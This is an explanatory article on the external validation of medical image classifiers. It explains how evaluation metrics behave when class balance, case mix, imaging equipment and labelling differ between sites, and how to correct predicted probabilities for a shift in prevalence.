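# External validation of medical image classifiers when class balance and patients differ

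## What external validation is and what its figures mean

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image of a patient, such as an X-ray, brain scan or skin photograph, and returns a diagnosis or a probability for each possible diagnosis. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with up to many millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure runs the network on images with known diagnoses and gradually adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. External validation means running the finished classifier, unchanged, on images of patients from a source not used in its development.

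External results are often worse than the developers' own. Part of the drop may be a real loss of ability on unfamiliar images, and part may come only from a different mix of patients, such as at a hospital where the disease is rarer. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how much each contributes.

The definitions below use an invented classifier as an example. An eye clinic has retinal photographs of 800 people with diabetes, one per person. Of these photographs, 160 (20%) show diabetic retinopathy, damage to the small blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. The other 640 show healthy retinas. The clinic's researchers want a network that flags the disease.

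### One model, three accuracies

The researchers randomly divide the patients into three groups. They train the model on 500 patients, which sets its parameters. They use another 100, called the validation set in machine learning, to choose which of several networks to keep, when to stop training, and above what score to call an image positive. The last 200 are the test set, which they don't use until they have made those choices. They have to split the data by patient. If one photograph of an eye were in the training set and another in the test set, information about the test images would reach the model during development, which is called data leakage.

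In medicine, "validation" means the final evaluation of a model, but in machine learning it means the adjustments made before that evaluation. *Designing deep learning studies in cancer diagnostics* (Kleppe, Skrede and colleagues) calls the data used for those adjustments the tuning set, which is clearer. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani and Klontzas, 2024) discourages the word "validation" and asks for "internal testing" and "external testing" instead. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) also objects that a "validated" model sounds like an approved one, when it may only have been tested, perhaps with poor results.

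After training, the clinic's network classifies all 500 training images correctly, so its in-sample accuracy in the strict sense is 100%. In internal validation on 200 held-out patients from the same clinic, it gets 186 right, or 93%. In external validation on 200 patients from a hospital in another city, again 40 with retinopathy and 160 without, it gets 166 right, or 83%. People sometimes also use "in-sample accuracy" for accuracy on the held-out images, which here would give the 100% and the 93% the same name.

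An accuracy of 100% on the training images is almost no evidence of how well a network will classify new ones. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network of about 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With the true labels, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 86% on unseen ones. They then replaced every training label with a random one, so that there was nothing to learn, and trained the same network again. It still reached 100% on the training images, but scored 9.8% on unseen ones, about what guessing among ten classes gives.

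A large enough network can be trained to fit arbitrary labels, image by image. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n images, where d is the number of values in each image. For the clinic's 500 training photographs, at a common size of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, this is about 152,000 parameters, a small fraction of what many image networks have. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, found that the network size needed to memorise random labels grows with the training set. A few hundred images are therefore easy to memorise, although each one needs more repetitions than it would in a larger set. Attri and Guth also trained twenty networks on the same random labels from different random starting points. The networks agreed on the training images, but on unseen images they became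 more confident while disagreeing more with one another.

A perfect training score doesn't show whether a network has learned the signs of disease or memorized its examples. It isn't a bad sign in itself, since the network trained on true labels also had one and did fine on new photographs. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) examines how a perfect fit can be harmless. Simpler models can also have misleading training scores. Collins and colleagues repeatedly fitted a plain regression model with 14 predictors, ten of them pure noise, to samples from a large trauma trial. With small samples, the model's apparent ability to rank patients, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. The figure from the full data was 0.815.

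The held-out 93% is much better evidence, but it only estimates how the network would do on more patients like the clinic's. Suppose the clinic had photographed patients with suspected disease using a newer camera that prints a date in the corner. The date would then predict retinopathy equally well in the training and test sets, and the network could score highly by detecting it. A feature that predicts the label in one dataset without being a sign of the disease is called a shortcut. Kleppe and colleagues cite a skin classifier that gave higher malignancy scores to lesions photographed beside a ruler. A random split cannot expose a shortcut because the shortcut is in both the training and test sets. For the same reason, Collins and colleagues object to calling the two parts of a split dataset "independent". They prefer cross-validation, which divides the data into, say, five or ten parts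 and holds out each in turn, though they allow that a single split may be unavoidable when a network takes too long to train repeatedly. Cross-validation wastes less data, but all the patients still come from the same clinic.

An experiment by Kleppe and colleagues shows how far a small development set can mislead. They trained networks to predict survival in bowel cancer from tissue slides and tested them on 1,122 patients from a separate trial. Networks developed on fewer than 250 patients did not do substantially better than random guessing on those patients. With 979 development patients, drawing them from four cohorts gave better external results than drawing them all from one, so the variety of patients mattered as well as the number.

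### Reading the confusion matrix

A confusion matrix is a table of counts for each combination of true state and model output. The matrix below is for the retinopathy network at the second hospital.

| | Flagged by the network | Cleared by the network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Healthy retina | 24 | 136 | 160 |
| Total | 54 | 146 | 200 |

The network outputs a probability, so to build the table the researchers had to choose a decision threshold, the score above which an image counts as positive. They used 0.5.

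Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that the network flags, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears, here 136 of 160, or 85%. Accuracy is the share of all patients that it gets right, here 166 of 200, or 83%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares it gets right in each class, here 75% and 85%, which gives 80%. Each class has equal weight however many patients it contains. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here 30 of 54, or 56%. A doctor looking at a flagged image needs the PPV, because sensitivity applies only to patients who have the disease, and the doctor doesn't yet know whether this patient does. PPV depends heavily on how common the disease is.

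The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) requires no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The second hospital's cohort contains 40 × 160 = 6,400 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. If the diseased patient scores higher in 5,504 of them, the AUC is 0.86. The AUC depends only on how the scores rank patients, which is both a strength and a limitation. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, even though no patient would then come near a sensible threshold.

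Cross-entropy loss, or log loss, depends on the probability that the model gave to the correct class. It is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over patients. A patient whose correct class was given 0.9 contributes 0.11 to the average, one given 0.1 contributes 2.30, and one given 0.01 contributes 4.61. Confident mistakes therefore raise the loss sharply, and two models with identical accuracy can have very different losses. A model that gets 166 of the 200 patients right and always gives its answer a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.79. If it gave the same answers a probability of 0.83, its loss would be 0.46. A rule that ignores the image and gives every patient a 20% chance of retinopathy has a loss of 0.50, so the overconfident model does worse than this rule by log loss, despite its 83% accuracy.

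The overconfident model is poorly calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities do not agree with observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 30% chance of disease, about 30 in 100 have it. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues describe a real example, the external validation of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The validation covered 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. The AUC was 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than the predicted probabilities implied, so the model systematically underestimated the risk of cancer.

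Doctors often use a 10% threshold with ADNEX, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each woman with cancer who gets the right one. At that threshold, the model in the ADNEX study found 414 cancers and missed 20, while flagging 164 benign tumours and clearing 296. Sensitivity is 95%, specificity 64% and accuracy only 79%. Accuracy looks poor because it counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equal errors, while doctors who choose this threshold consider a missed cancer worse.

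### When most images belong to one class

Suppose 950 of 1,000 images are healthy. A program that labels every image healthy has 95% accuracy, but its sensitivity is zero and its balanced accuracy is 50%. A useful classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity correctly labels 45 of the 50 diseased images and 855 of the 950 healthy ones. Its accuracy is 90%, five points lower than the first program's.

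This majority-class baseline, the accuracy obtained by always naming the most common class, should be reported with every accuracy figure. For the retinopathy network it is 80%, so the 83% at the second hospital is only three points above it. In *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021) use a worked example with 90 negative and 10 positive images to warn that accuracy can mislead. Their classifier has 85% accuracy but finds only half of the positives. They don't point out that calling every image negative would have scored 90%, which makes the warning stronger. For any measure sensitive to imbalance, *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) recommends reporting a baseline of guesses that follow the class proportions.

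Class imbalance also affects training. Training minimises the average loss over all images, so the most common class contributes most to that average, and Kulkarni and colleagues note that trained models tend to favour it. Remedies include showing the model images from the rare class more often or giving errors on them more weight.

Balanced accuracy is a common choice for uneven datasets because it doesn't reward a classifier for always predicting the majority class. However, *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) describes cases where accuracy and balanced accuracy are both high despite many false positives. If 10 of 1,000 people have a disease, a classifier that finds 9 of them and wrongly flags 99 healthy people scores 90% on both measures but has a PPV of 8%. In *Metrics Reloaded*, Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022) therefore want researchers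 to record class imbalance, among other dataset properties, before they choose a measure.

Kulkarni and colleagues call the AUC overly optimistic for imbalanced data. Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for that. They argue that the AUC measures ranking, and that not measuring the burden of false alarms doesn't make it wrong. The second view seems right, provided that the PPV or the raw counts are reported with the AUC.

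### How the second cohort can differ

The second hospital in the example had the same share of diseased patients as the clinic, but this is rarely true in practice. Class balance is the first thing to compare between two cohorts. The simplest case is a prevalence shift, in which the proportion of diseased patients changes but the images within each class look the same.

Case mix is the make-up of a cohort by age, sex, severity, other illnesses and similar traits. Advanced retinopathy, with bleeding across the retina, is easier to see than a few tiny bulges in the vessels, so a hospital that receives early cases gives the network a harder task even if the class balance is identical. Winkler, Zsidai and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, describe a hypothetical system developed on young, fairly healthy patients at a private hospital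 and then sold to a public hospital where many patients have existing conditions. Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, in *The Challenge Dataset*, tested a similar situation at a Canadian community health system. On locally selected chest X-rays, sensitivity was about 21 percentage points lower than developers had reported and specificity about 10 points lower. Performance was even worse on images chosen for critical or unusual findings.

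Images vary because cameras and scanners differ in resolution, colour, contrast and field of view, and because operators position patients differently. Standardising the images does not always remove these differences. Kulkarni and colleagues cite work in which models could still tell which scanner an image came from after state-of-the-art processing meant to prevent this.

Differences in how sites label their images are easy to overlook because the labels are often called "truth". One site may take its diagnoses from a single reader, another from a panel, and a third from software that searches written reports, which often omit findings that were not relevant at the time. Readers also disagree. Kulkarni and colleagues quote agreement between readers of 0.24 to 0.63 for various findings on chest X-rays, on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In another study they cite, discussion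 among radiologists raised consensus from 41.8% after independent readings to 96.8%. If one ophthalmologist labelled the clinic's photographs and a stricter panel labelled the hospital's, some of the network's 10 misses may be mild cases that the ophthalmologist would also have called healthy. Those cases would count as errors even though the network had correctly reproduced the clinic's standard.

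These differences usually occur together. A specialist hospital has a higher proportion of patients with disease, more severe cases, better cameras and more expert readers than a screening van, so a single accuracy figure from each place combines the effects of all four.

External validation studies differ in whether they change the time, the place or the kind of patient. Testing the retinopathy network on next year's patients at the same clinic checks for drift over time, while the cameras, doctors and most habits stay nearly the same. Kleppe and colleagues call this narrow validation. It is at best a limited form of external validation, and whether to call it external at all is a matter of judgment. Testing at another hospital or in another country, which they call broad validation, brings in new equipment, new readers and usually a new class balance. Testing on another kind of patient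 goes further still, as when a model built on adults is tested on children. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes reproducibility, which is performance in a population and setting like the original, from transportability, which is performance in a deliberately different one. If a model performs worse in children, that does not prove it was bad for adults, and good performance at the same clinic a year later is weak evidence that it will work in children.

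### Freezing the model before the test

The network's parameters, the preprocessing and the threshold must all be fixed before the researchers see any external result. Riley and colleagues exclude refitting from the definition of external validation. The researchers apply the model as its developers specified it and measure its errors.

Hardly anyone would retrain a network on the test patients and call the result external. Less obvious violations occur in the other two parts. One of these is preprocessing, which means steps such as cropping the black border of a retinal photograph, resizing it and adjusting its brightness. If the researchers adjust brightness using the average across the new hospital's 200 photographs, each patient's result depends on the other patients in the cohort, and the model has adapted to the hospital before the test begins. Kleppe and colleagues ask for a protocol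 under which a patient's prediction does not depend on the order of testing and is identical if the patient is tested twice.

Adjusting the threshold on the external patients is more tempting. At a threshold of 0.5, the retinopathy network was 83% accurate at the second hospital. If the researchers notice that healthy eyes there get higher scores than at the clinic and raise the threshold to 0.6, the network flags 28 of the 40 diseased patients and clears 150 of the 160 healthy ones, so accuracy rises to 89%. But the network itself has not improved, and a doctor who installed it with its original setting would have got 83%. Even a rule fixed in advance, such as "use whatever threshold gives 90% sensitivity", has this fault if the researchers work out the threshold on the external patients, because it hides any shift in the scores. Adjusting a model to a new site can be medically sensible,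 but the adjusted model must then be tested on other patients, because those used for the adjustment have become tuning data.

Because the AUC hides the same shift, Kleppe and colleagues want the main analysis to use a fixed threshold when the medical question has a yes-or-no answer, with balanced accuracy as a possible measure. Van Calster and colleagues object to such summary measures. When they recalibrated ADNEX so that its probabilities better matched the observed cancers, most of the classification summaries got markedly worse. A measure that gets worse when a model's probabilities become more accurate is a poor guide to the model's performance. Van Calster and colleagues would instead report the AUC, a measure of clinical benefit and a calibration plot, which compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies and so shows a shift directly. These are better when they are available,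 but Riley and colleagues observe that many researchers publish no calibration plot. Without one, sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold are the most useful figures a reader can get.

Even when the model is frozen, researchers can run many analyses and present the best one as the main result. Kleppe and colleagues reviewed 50 prominent deep-learning studies in cancer diagnostics that used an external cohort. Researchers reported results using a categorisation chosen without reference to that cohort in 34 of the studies, and specified the main analysis beforehand in only 8.

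## How a change in class balance alone moves accuracy and loss

A classifier can lose 20 points of accuracy between one hospital and the next without getting any worse at recognising either diseased or healthy patients. All that has to change is the prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. Write π for the prevalence. Sensitivity is the accuracy among diseased patients and specificity the accuracy among healthy ones, so weighting each by the size of its group gives

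accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity.

Suppose one team develops a network at a referral hospital where 80% of patients have the disease, and another tests it at a screening clinic where 20% do. Its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity 0.60 at both sites, so this is a pure prevalence shift. The results for 1,000 patients at each site are as follows.

| | Hospital, 80% diseased | Clinic, 20% diseased |
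|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients flagged | 760 of 800 | 190 of 200 |
| Healthy patients cleared | 120 of 200 | 480 of 800 |
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.775 | 0.775 |

The network wrongly flags 40% of healthy patients at both sites. These errors have little effect on accuracy at the hospital, where a fifth of patients are healthy, but a large effect at the clinic, where four fifths are. Always predicting the more common class would give an accuracy of 0.80 at either site, while the network scores 0.88 at the hospital and 0.67 at the clinic. Its negative results are more reliable at the clinic, though. Only 2% of the patients it clears there have the disease (10 of 490), compared with 25% at the hospital (40 of 160).

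The change in accuracy equals the change in prevalence multiplied by the difference between sensitivity and specificity, here −0.60 × 0.35 = −0.21. If the two rates are equal, prevalence has no effect on accuracy. If they are swapped, so that sensitivity is 0.60 and specificity is 0.95, accuracy rises from 0.67 at the hospital to 0.88 at the clinic. A higher external than internal accuracy therefore does not prove that a network performs well on new patients.

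The formula can also split an observed drop in accuracy into a part due to class balance and a part due to changes in sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the clinic had measured a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.55, giving an accuracy of 0.61, 27 points below the hospital's. The hospital's sensitivity and specificity would have given 0.67 at the clinic's prevalence, so class balance explains 21 points of the drop and the lower rates explain six. The split depends on which prevalence is used, since the same lower rates would have reduced accuracy by nine points at the hospital's prevalence. It also doesn't show why the rates fell, which might be because of milder disease, another camera or stricter labels. Any external validation that reports sensitivity, specificity and both prevalences supplies the numbers needed. Class balance explains none of the retinopathy network's fall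 in accuracy from 93% to 83%, because the two sites had the same share of diseased patients.

### Which classifier is better can depend on the class balance

The network above and the one with its sensitivity and specificity swapped both have a balanced accuracy of 0.775, so they have the same accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients. The first network is more accurate when prevalence is above 50%, and the second is more accurate when it is below.

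With more than two classes, as in brain tumour datasets that contain several tumour types, accuracy is the sum of each class's share multiplied by the proportion of that class the model gets right. A change in class shares can therefore reverse which of two models is more accurate if each is better on different classes. Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026), in *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, found such a reversal between two prompts for the same model, MedGemma-27b-it, a medical model that takes an image and a written request and answers in text. They asked it to sort small images of bowel tissue into nine types, with one prompt requesting the three most likely types in order and the other requesting one label and a confidence. The ranked list was about five percentage points more accurate on a sample with 200 images of each type,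 but 2.6 points less accurate on the whole validation set, where class shares differed from equal shares by up to a factor of four.

Sinhal and colleagues had presented this advantage as a secondary headline result and had to drop it. They attribute the reversal to the model recognising cancer tissue fairly often and mucus almost never, which made the result depend heavily on the weight of each class. At the external centre, the ranked list still led by nearly seven points at natural frequencies. These are the proportions of images in the released dataset, not necessarily how often a pathologist would see each tissue.

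### The same sum for loss

Cross-entropy loss is also an average over patients, so it splits in the same way:

loss = π × mean loss on diseased patients + (1 − π) × mean loss on healthy patients.

If the network's mean loss is 0.15 on diseased patients and 0.70 on healthy ones, its mean loss over all patients is 0.26 at the hospital and 0.59 at the clinic. The loss more than doubles because a larger share of the clinic's patients are healthy, although the network gives each kind of image the same probabilities at both sites.

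A useful baseline is again the rule that ignores the image and predicts the local prevalence, π, for every patient. Its loss is −π ln π − (1 − π) ln(1 − π), which is 0.50 at a prevalence of either 80% or 20%. The network's loss is about half the baseline's at the hospital but higher than the baseline's at the clinic, where the baseline predicts 20% for every patient. The comparison is slightly unfair to the network, which was not given the clinic's prevalence. A rule that kept predicting 80% at the clinic would have a loss of 1.33.

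Accuracy and loss usually get worse together, but one can improve while the other gets worse, because confidence affects only the loss. Suppose a model classifies 80% of diseased patients correctly, giving the true class a probability of 0.90, and gives the true class 0.40 for the rest. It classifies 90% of healthy patients correctly, also with a probability of 0.90, but gives the true class only 0.01 for the other 10%. Its mean loss is 0.27 on diseased patients and 0.56 on healthy ones. When prevalence falls from 80% to 20%, accuracy rises from 0.82 to 0.88, but loss also rises, from 0.33 to 0.50, because a larger share of the errors are confident.

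### Correcting the probabilities

Much of the extra loss at the clinic comes from an out-of-date assumption inside the network, and simple arithmetic can remove it. The odds of disease are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. By Bayes' theorem, the odds for a patient with a given image are the product of two factors:

odds of disease = π / (1 − π) × (how common such an image is among the diseased / how common it is among the healthy).

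A network trained at the hospital has learned the product of both factors. At the clinic only the first has changed, so it is enough to divide out the old prevalence odds and multiply by the new ones. Taking logarithms turns this into an addition. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, and

new logit = old logit + ln[π_new / (1 − π_new)] − ln[π_old / (1 − π_old)].

When prevalence falls from 80% at the hospital to 20% at the clinic, the prevalence odds fall from 4 to 0.25, and the correction lowers every logit by 2.77. If the network gives a patient a 90% probability of disease before the correction, the odds are 9 and the logit is 2.20. After the correction, the logit is −0.58, the odds are 9/16, and the probability is 36%, so a clinic patient with the same image is probably healthy. A clinic patient is more likely to be diseased than not only if the uncorrected score is above 0.94.

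*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the general formula for several classes, which was already well known. The formula multiplies the probability of each class by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then rescales the results to sum to one.

With two classes, the correction shifts every logit by the same amount, so it does not change the ranking of patients or the AUC. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the network's sensitivity falls and its specificity rises, which suits a place where most patients are healthy. If the network was well calibrated at the hospital, its expected loss at the clinic after the correction is no higher than the yardstick's 0.50.

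A frozen model can include a correction of this kind as long as the researchers write down the rule before the test and take the clinic's prevalence from existing records, not from the test patients' diagnoses.

### When the correction is valid

The formula assumes that only prevalence differs between the sites, and that images within each class have the same distribution at both. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) defends this assumption for diagnosis on causal grounds. Disease causes the appearance of the image, so an outbreak of pneumonia produces more X-rays with pneumonia, while pneumonia itself may look the same as before. The paper contrasts this with covariate shift, under which the mix of images changes but a given image keeps the same probability of disease, so no correction would be needed. That assumption fails in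 an epidemic, when the same cough is much stronger evidence of the disease.

The causal argument is sound but incomplete, because an image also depends on the scanner and on how far the disease has advanced. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses the term conditional shift when a disease looks different across populations, devices or protocols, and concept shift when the diagnostic criteria change. Correcting for prevalence fixes neither. If the screening clinic in the invented example were real, it would probably see earlier disease than the referral hospital. The network would give patients with faint signs low scores, and the correction would lower those scores further.

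The external datasets that researchers use seem rarely to differ from the training data in prevalence alone. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) lists the differences between several public collections. The scanner, prevalence and population all differ between CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, two large sets of chest X-rays. The same three things differ between EyePACS, a large set of retinal photographs, and the two smaller sets often used to test models trained on it.

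Saerens and colleagues also require that the network's original probabilities be reasonably accurate for the original prevalence, and that whoever assembled the training set chose patients by diagnosis alone. Selecting 500 diseased and 500 healthy patients at random meets the second condition, but keeping only the clearest examples of each does not, because those images are no longer typical of their class.

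### Training on a rebalanced dataset

The "old prevalence" in the formula is the share of training examples that show disease, which may differ from the share of diseased patients in the dataset. Developers often change it deliberately to improve detection of a rare class. If 10% of the images show disease and the developers repeat those images until they make up half of the training examples, the network learns as if prevalence were 50%. Its odds will then be nine times too high for ordinary patients from the same hospital, so a patient with a score of 0.90 actually has a 50% chance of disease.

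Class weights have the same effect by another route. Giving each diseased image a weight of w in the training loss changes the average just as w copies of the image would. The implied prevalence is

w × π / (w × π + 1 − π),

so a weight of 4 in a dataset with 20% disease also implies 50%. Someone who compares the dataset with the clinic, finds 20% in both and concludes that no correction is needed will be wrong. A test set balanced in the same way as the training data would not reveal the mistake either.

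Most of the evidence on how rebalancing affects probabilities comes from tables of clinical measurements, where it is fairly consistent. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones. It describes 2022 experiments with logistic regression in which repeating rare cases, discarding common ones and SMOTE all made the models strongly overestimate risk without raising the AUC. They improved the balance between sensitivity and specificity, but only as much as moving the threshold would have. A later project with 1,566 prediction models from four health databases also found overestimated risks and generally no gain in AUC. None of the 71 empirical studies the review collected reported a measure of calibration. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), which re-ran a range of published clinical prediction tasks, advises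 against routine rebalancing when the aim is a reliable probability.

It is less clear whether the damage can be undone. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested two methods based on decision trees on five public datasets and measured expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Discarding common cases raised that error from 0.008 to 0.395 in the dataset where one class was 70 times as frequent as the other. SMOTE added only 0.009 on average. The prevalence formula corrected the effect of discarding cases but not that of SMOTE, because SMOTE's artificial examples change what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is. Liu found that refitting the probabilities on held-out data removed the damage in both cases, but the SMOTE review cites simulations from 2025 in which such refitting did not always work. Neither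 result comes from medical images, so the safest course is to check calibration on held-out patients at the natural prevalence.

Balanced training data can still be useful. Lipton and colleagues recommend collecting equal numbers of each class when the future prevalence is unknown, because a model trained on such data can be corrected for a prevalence shift in any direction. They mean collecting new, real examples of the rare class, which add more information than repeated ones, and they assume that the model will then be corrected for the actual prevalence.

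### Estimating an unknown prevalence

A clinic that installs a network may not know how many of its patients have the disease. If the images within each class are unchanged, the network's own answers on unlabelled images contain enough information to estimate it. The share of patients flagged, f, is made up of true and false alarms:

f = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the prevalence gives

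π = (f − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The example network flags 510 of the clinic's 1,000 patients. With the hospital's sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.60, the estimated prevalence is (0.51 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 0.20, which is correct. Using the share of patients flagged as the estimate would give 0.51. Epidemiologists used this estimator in the 1960s, and Saerens and colleagues describe it as the standard method of their time. Lipton and colleagues proved that its general form, which uses a confusion matrix for any number of classes, converges on the true prevalence as the data grow.

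Lipton and colleagues illustrate the problem with a pneumonia detector trained in August. For months it flags 0.1% of X-rays, which matches the true rate, but in one week in January it flags 5%. They suspect that the true rate is now above 5%, which is consistent with the formula. If the detector finds 80% of cases, its false alarm rate in August must have been about 0.02%. With the same two rates in January, flagging 5% of X-rays implies that about 6% of patients have pneumonia.

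The method can use a poorly calibrated or inaccurate network, as long as it separates the classes to some degree. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the network is guessing, and the formula gives no estimate because its denominator is zero. When the sum is close to 1, small sampling errors cause large errors in the estimate. A change in the images is a more serious danger. If the clinic's camera lowers specificity from 0.60 to 0.55, the network flags 55% of patients and the formula returns a prevalence of 27% instead of 20%, with no sign of the error in the output. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the old images to the estimated prevalence and then comparing them with the new ones. A large remaining difference is evidence that more than the prevalence has changed.

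Saerens and colleagues proposed an alternative that uses the probabilities themselves. It applies the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, a general method for fitting models when some of the data are missing, in this case the diagnoses. The method starts with the training prevalence as its estimate. It then repeatedly corrects every patient's probability for the current estimate and takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the next one. Suppose a network trained at 50% prevalence gives five patients probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Their average is 0.34. Correcting each probability for a prevalence of 34% lowers the average to 0.26, the next round gives 0.22, and the estimate settles near 0.18. In practice, the method needs far more than five patients.

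The method worked well on artificial data and on three medical datasets, which contained measurements rather than images. For the medical tests, Saerens and colleagues trained small networks on 50 patients from each class and tested them on data in which the smaller class made up 20%.

| Dataset | Share of smaller class estimated by EM | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected with the estimate | Accuracy, corrected with the true share |
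|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

Always predicting the larger class would have scored 80% on each of these test sets. Correction raised accuracy by eight or nine points for diabetes and liver disorders, but even with the true prevalence, the corrected networks scored below 80% on two of the three sets. Networks with accurate probabilities would have reached at least 80% after correction, so these networks, trained on only 100 patients each, were probably badly calibrated to begin with. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), which adds to this family of methods, distinguishes several grades of calibration. The strictest, which few networks are likely to meet, requires the probability of every class to be right for every image.

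An unnecessary correction can also slightly reduce accuracy. On the artificial data, when the prevalence had not changed, correcting for a shift lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%. Both groups therefore recommend testing for a shift before correcting for one. Saerens and colleagues test whether the new prevalence explains the data significantly better than the old one. Lipton and colleagues compare the distribution of the network's outputs at the two sites. A new scanner can also change this distribution, so a difference doesn't by itself show that prevalence is the cause.

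### An experiment on thirty medical tasks

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) measured how much changes in class balance matter for medical image classification. They collected 30 public classification tasks with between 1,200 and 121,583 images each, including X-rays, brain scans, retinal photographs, microscope images and frames from endoscopy and keyhole surgery. Twenty-four tasks had two classes, and the other six had up to eight.

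For each task, they used half of the images to train a ResNet34, a standard image network of moderate size, with the classes in equal proportion. They used 10% for tuning and calibration, and another 10%, with balanced classes, as the development test set. The remaining 30% represented data from a new hospital. From these images they drew test sets in which the most common class was between 1 and 10 times as frequent as the rarest. In a two-class task, a ratio of 10 means that 91% of the images belong to one class and 9% to the other. All the images in a task came from the same source, so only class balance changed systematically.

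Calibration error grew as the class balance moved away from that of the development data. Temperature scaling, the usual remedy, didn't solve the problem because it divides all of a network's logits by one number, which can make the network less confident overall but cannot shift its answers towards a particular class. Godau and colleagues added a constant for each class to make that shift possible. They fitted the divisor and the constants on the calibration images, weighting each class by its expected share at the new site divided by its share in the calibration set. This kept the calibration error close to zero over the whole range of class balances. In effect, the method applies the Bayes correction and also corrects the network's original miscalibration.

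The experiment also tested decision rules. A network normally predicts the class with the highest probability. After the probabilities were recalibrated, this rule gave close to the best possible accuracy, and errors fell by an average of 25% relative to the uncorrected networks. Thresholds tuned on the development set did not transfer to test sets with a different class balance. The highest-probability rule was not the best for the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with PPV, or for the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between true and predicted classes.

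F1 and MCC, like accuracy, depend on prevalence. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 has an MCC of 0.70 when half of the patients are diseased and 0.56 when 10% are. Across the 30 tasks, the scores of uncorrected networks on the development set differed from those on the shifted sets by up to 0.18 for accuracy, 0.46 for F1 and 0.32 for MCC. After recalibration, the largest gap in accuracy was 0.41, but this does not mean that the method failed. A weak network recalibrated for a class ratio of 10 to 1 will predict the more common class nearly every time. A network that always predicts that class has an accuracy of 0.50 on a balanced set and 0.91 at a ratio of 10 to 1, a difference of 0.41. The weak network's high accuracy at the new site is therefore almost worthless. Balanced accuracy and AUC were stable throughout.

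As a measure that can be carried from one site to another, Godau and colleagues recommend expected cost. It extends the accuracy formula by putting a price on each kind of error:

expected cost = π × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a missed case + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm.

If missed cases and false alarms both have a weight of 1, the weighted error rate is 1 minus accuracy. To estimate it for a new site, researchers measure the rates of missed cases and false alarms on the development data and insert the prevalence they expect at the site. The weights also determine the threshold. If a missed case is five times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should act on any calibrated probability above one in six. The clinic patient whose score fell from 90% to 36% should then be flagged after all.

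The workflow they propose has five steps:

1. Estimate the prevalence at the new site from medical records, epidemiological studies or unlabelled images, and check that the disease causes the appearance of the image and not the reverse.
2. Recalibrate the network's outputs for that prevalence.
3. Choose expected cost, with the new prevalence, as the measure of performance.
4. Derive the decision rule from the costs and the recalibrated probabilities.
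5. Validate the result on real data from the new site.

Until the last step, none of this requires retraining or labelled images from the new site. It was far from common practice when Godau and colleagues wrote. Of 53 publications between 2020 and early 2023 that used any of the same datasets, one mentioned recalibration, and about three quarters didn't report how they turned probabilities into decisions. Godau and colleagues published an extended version in the journal *Medical Image Analysis* in 2025. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), the report of the RARE25 challenge on early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, cites that version as one reason to take prevalence seriously.

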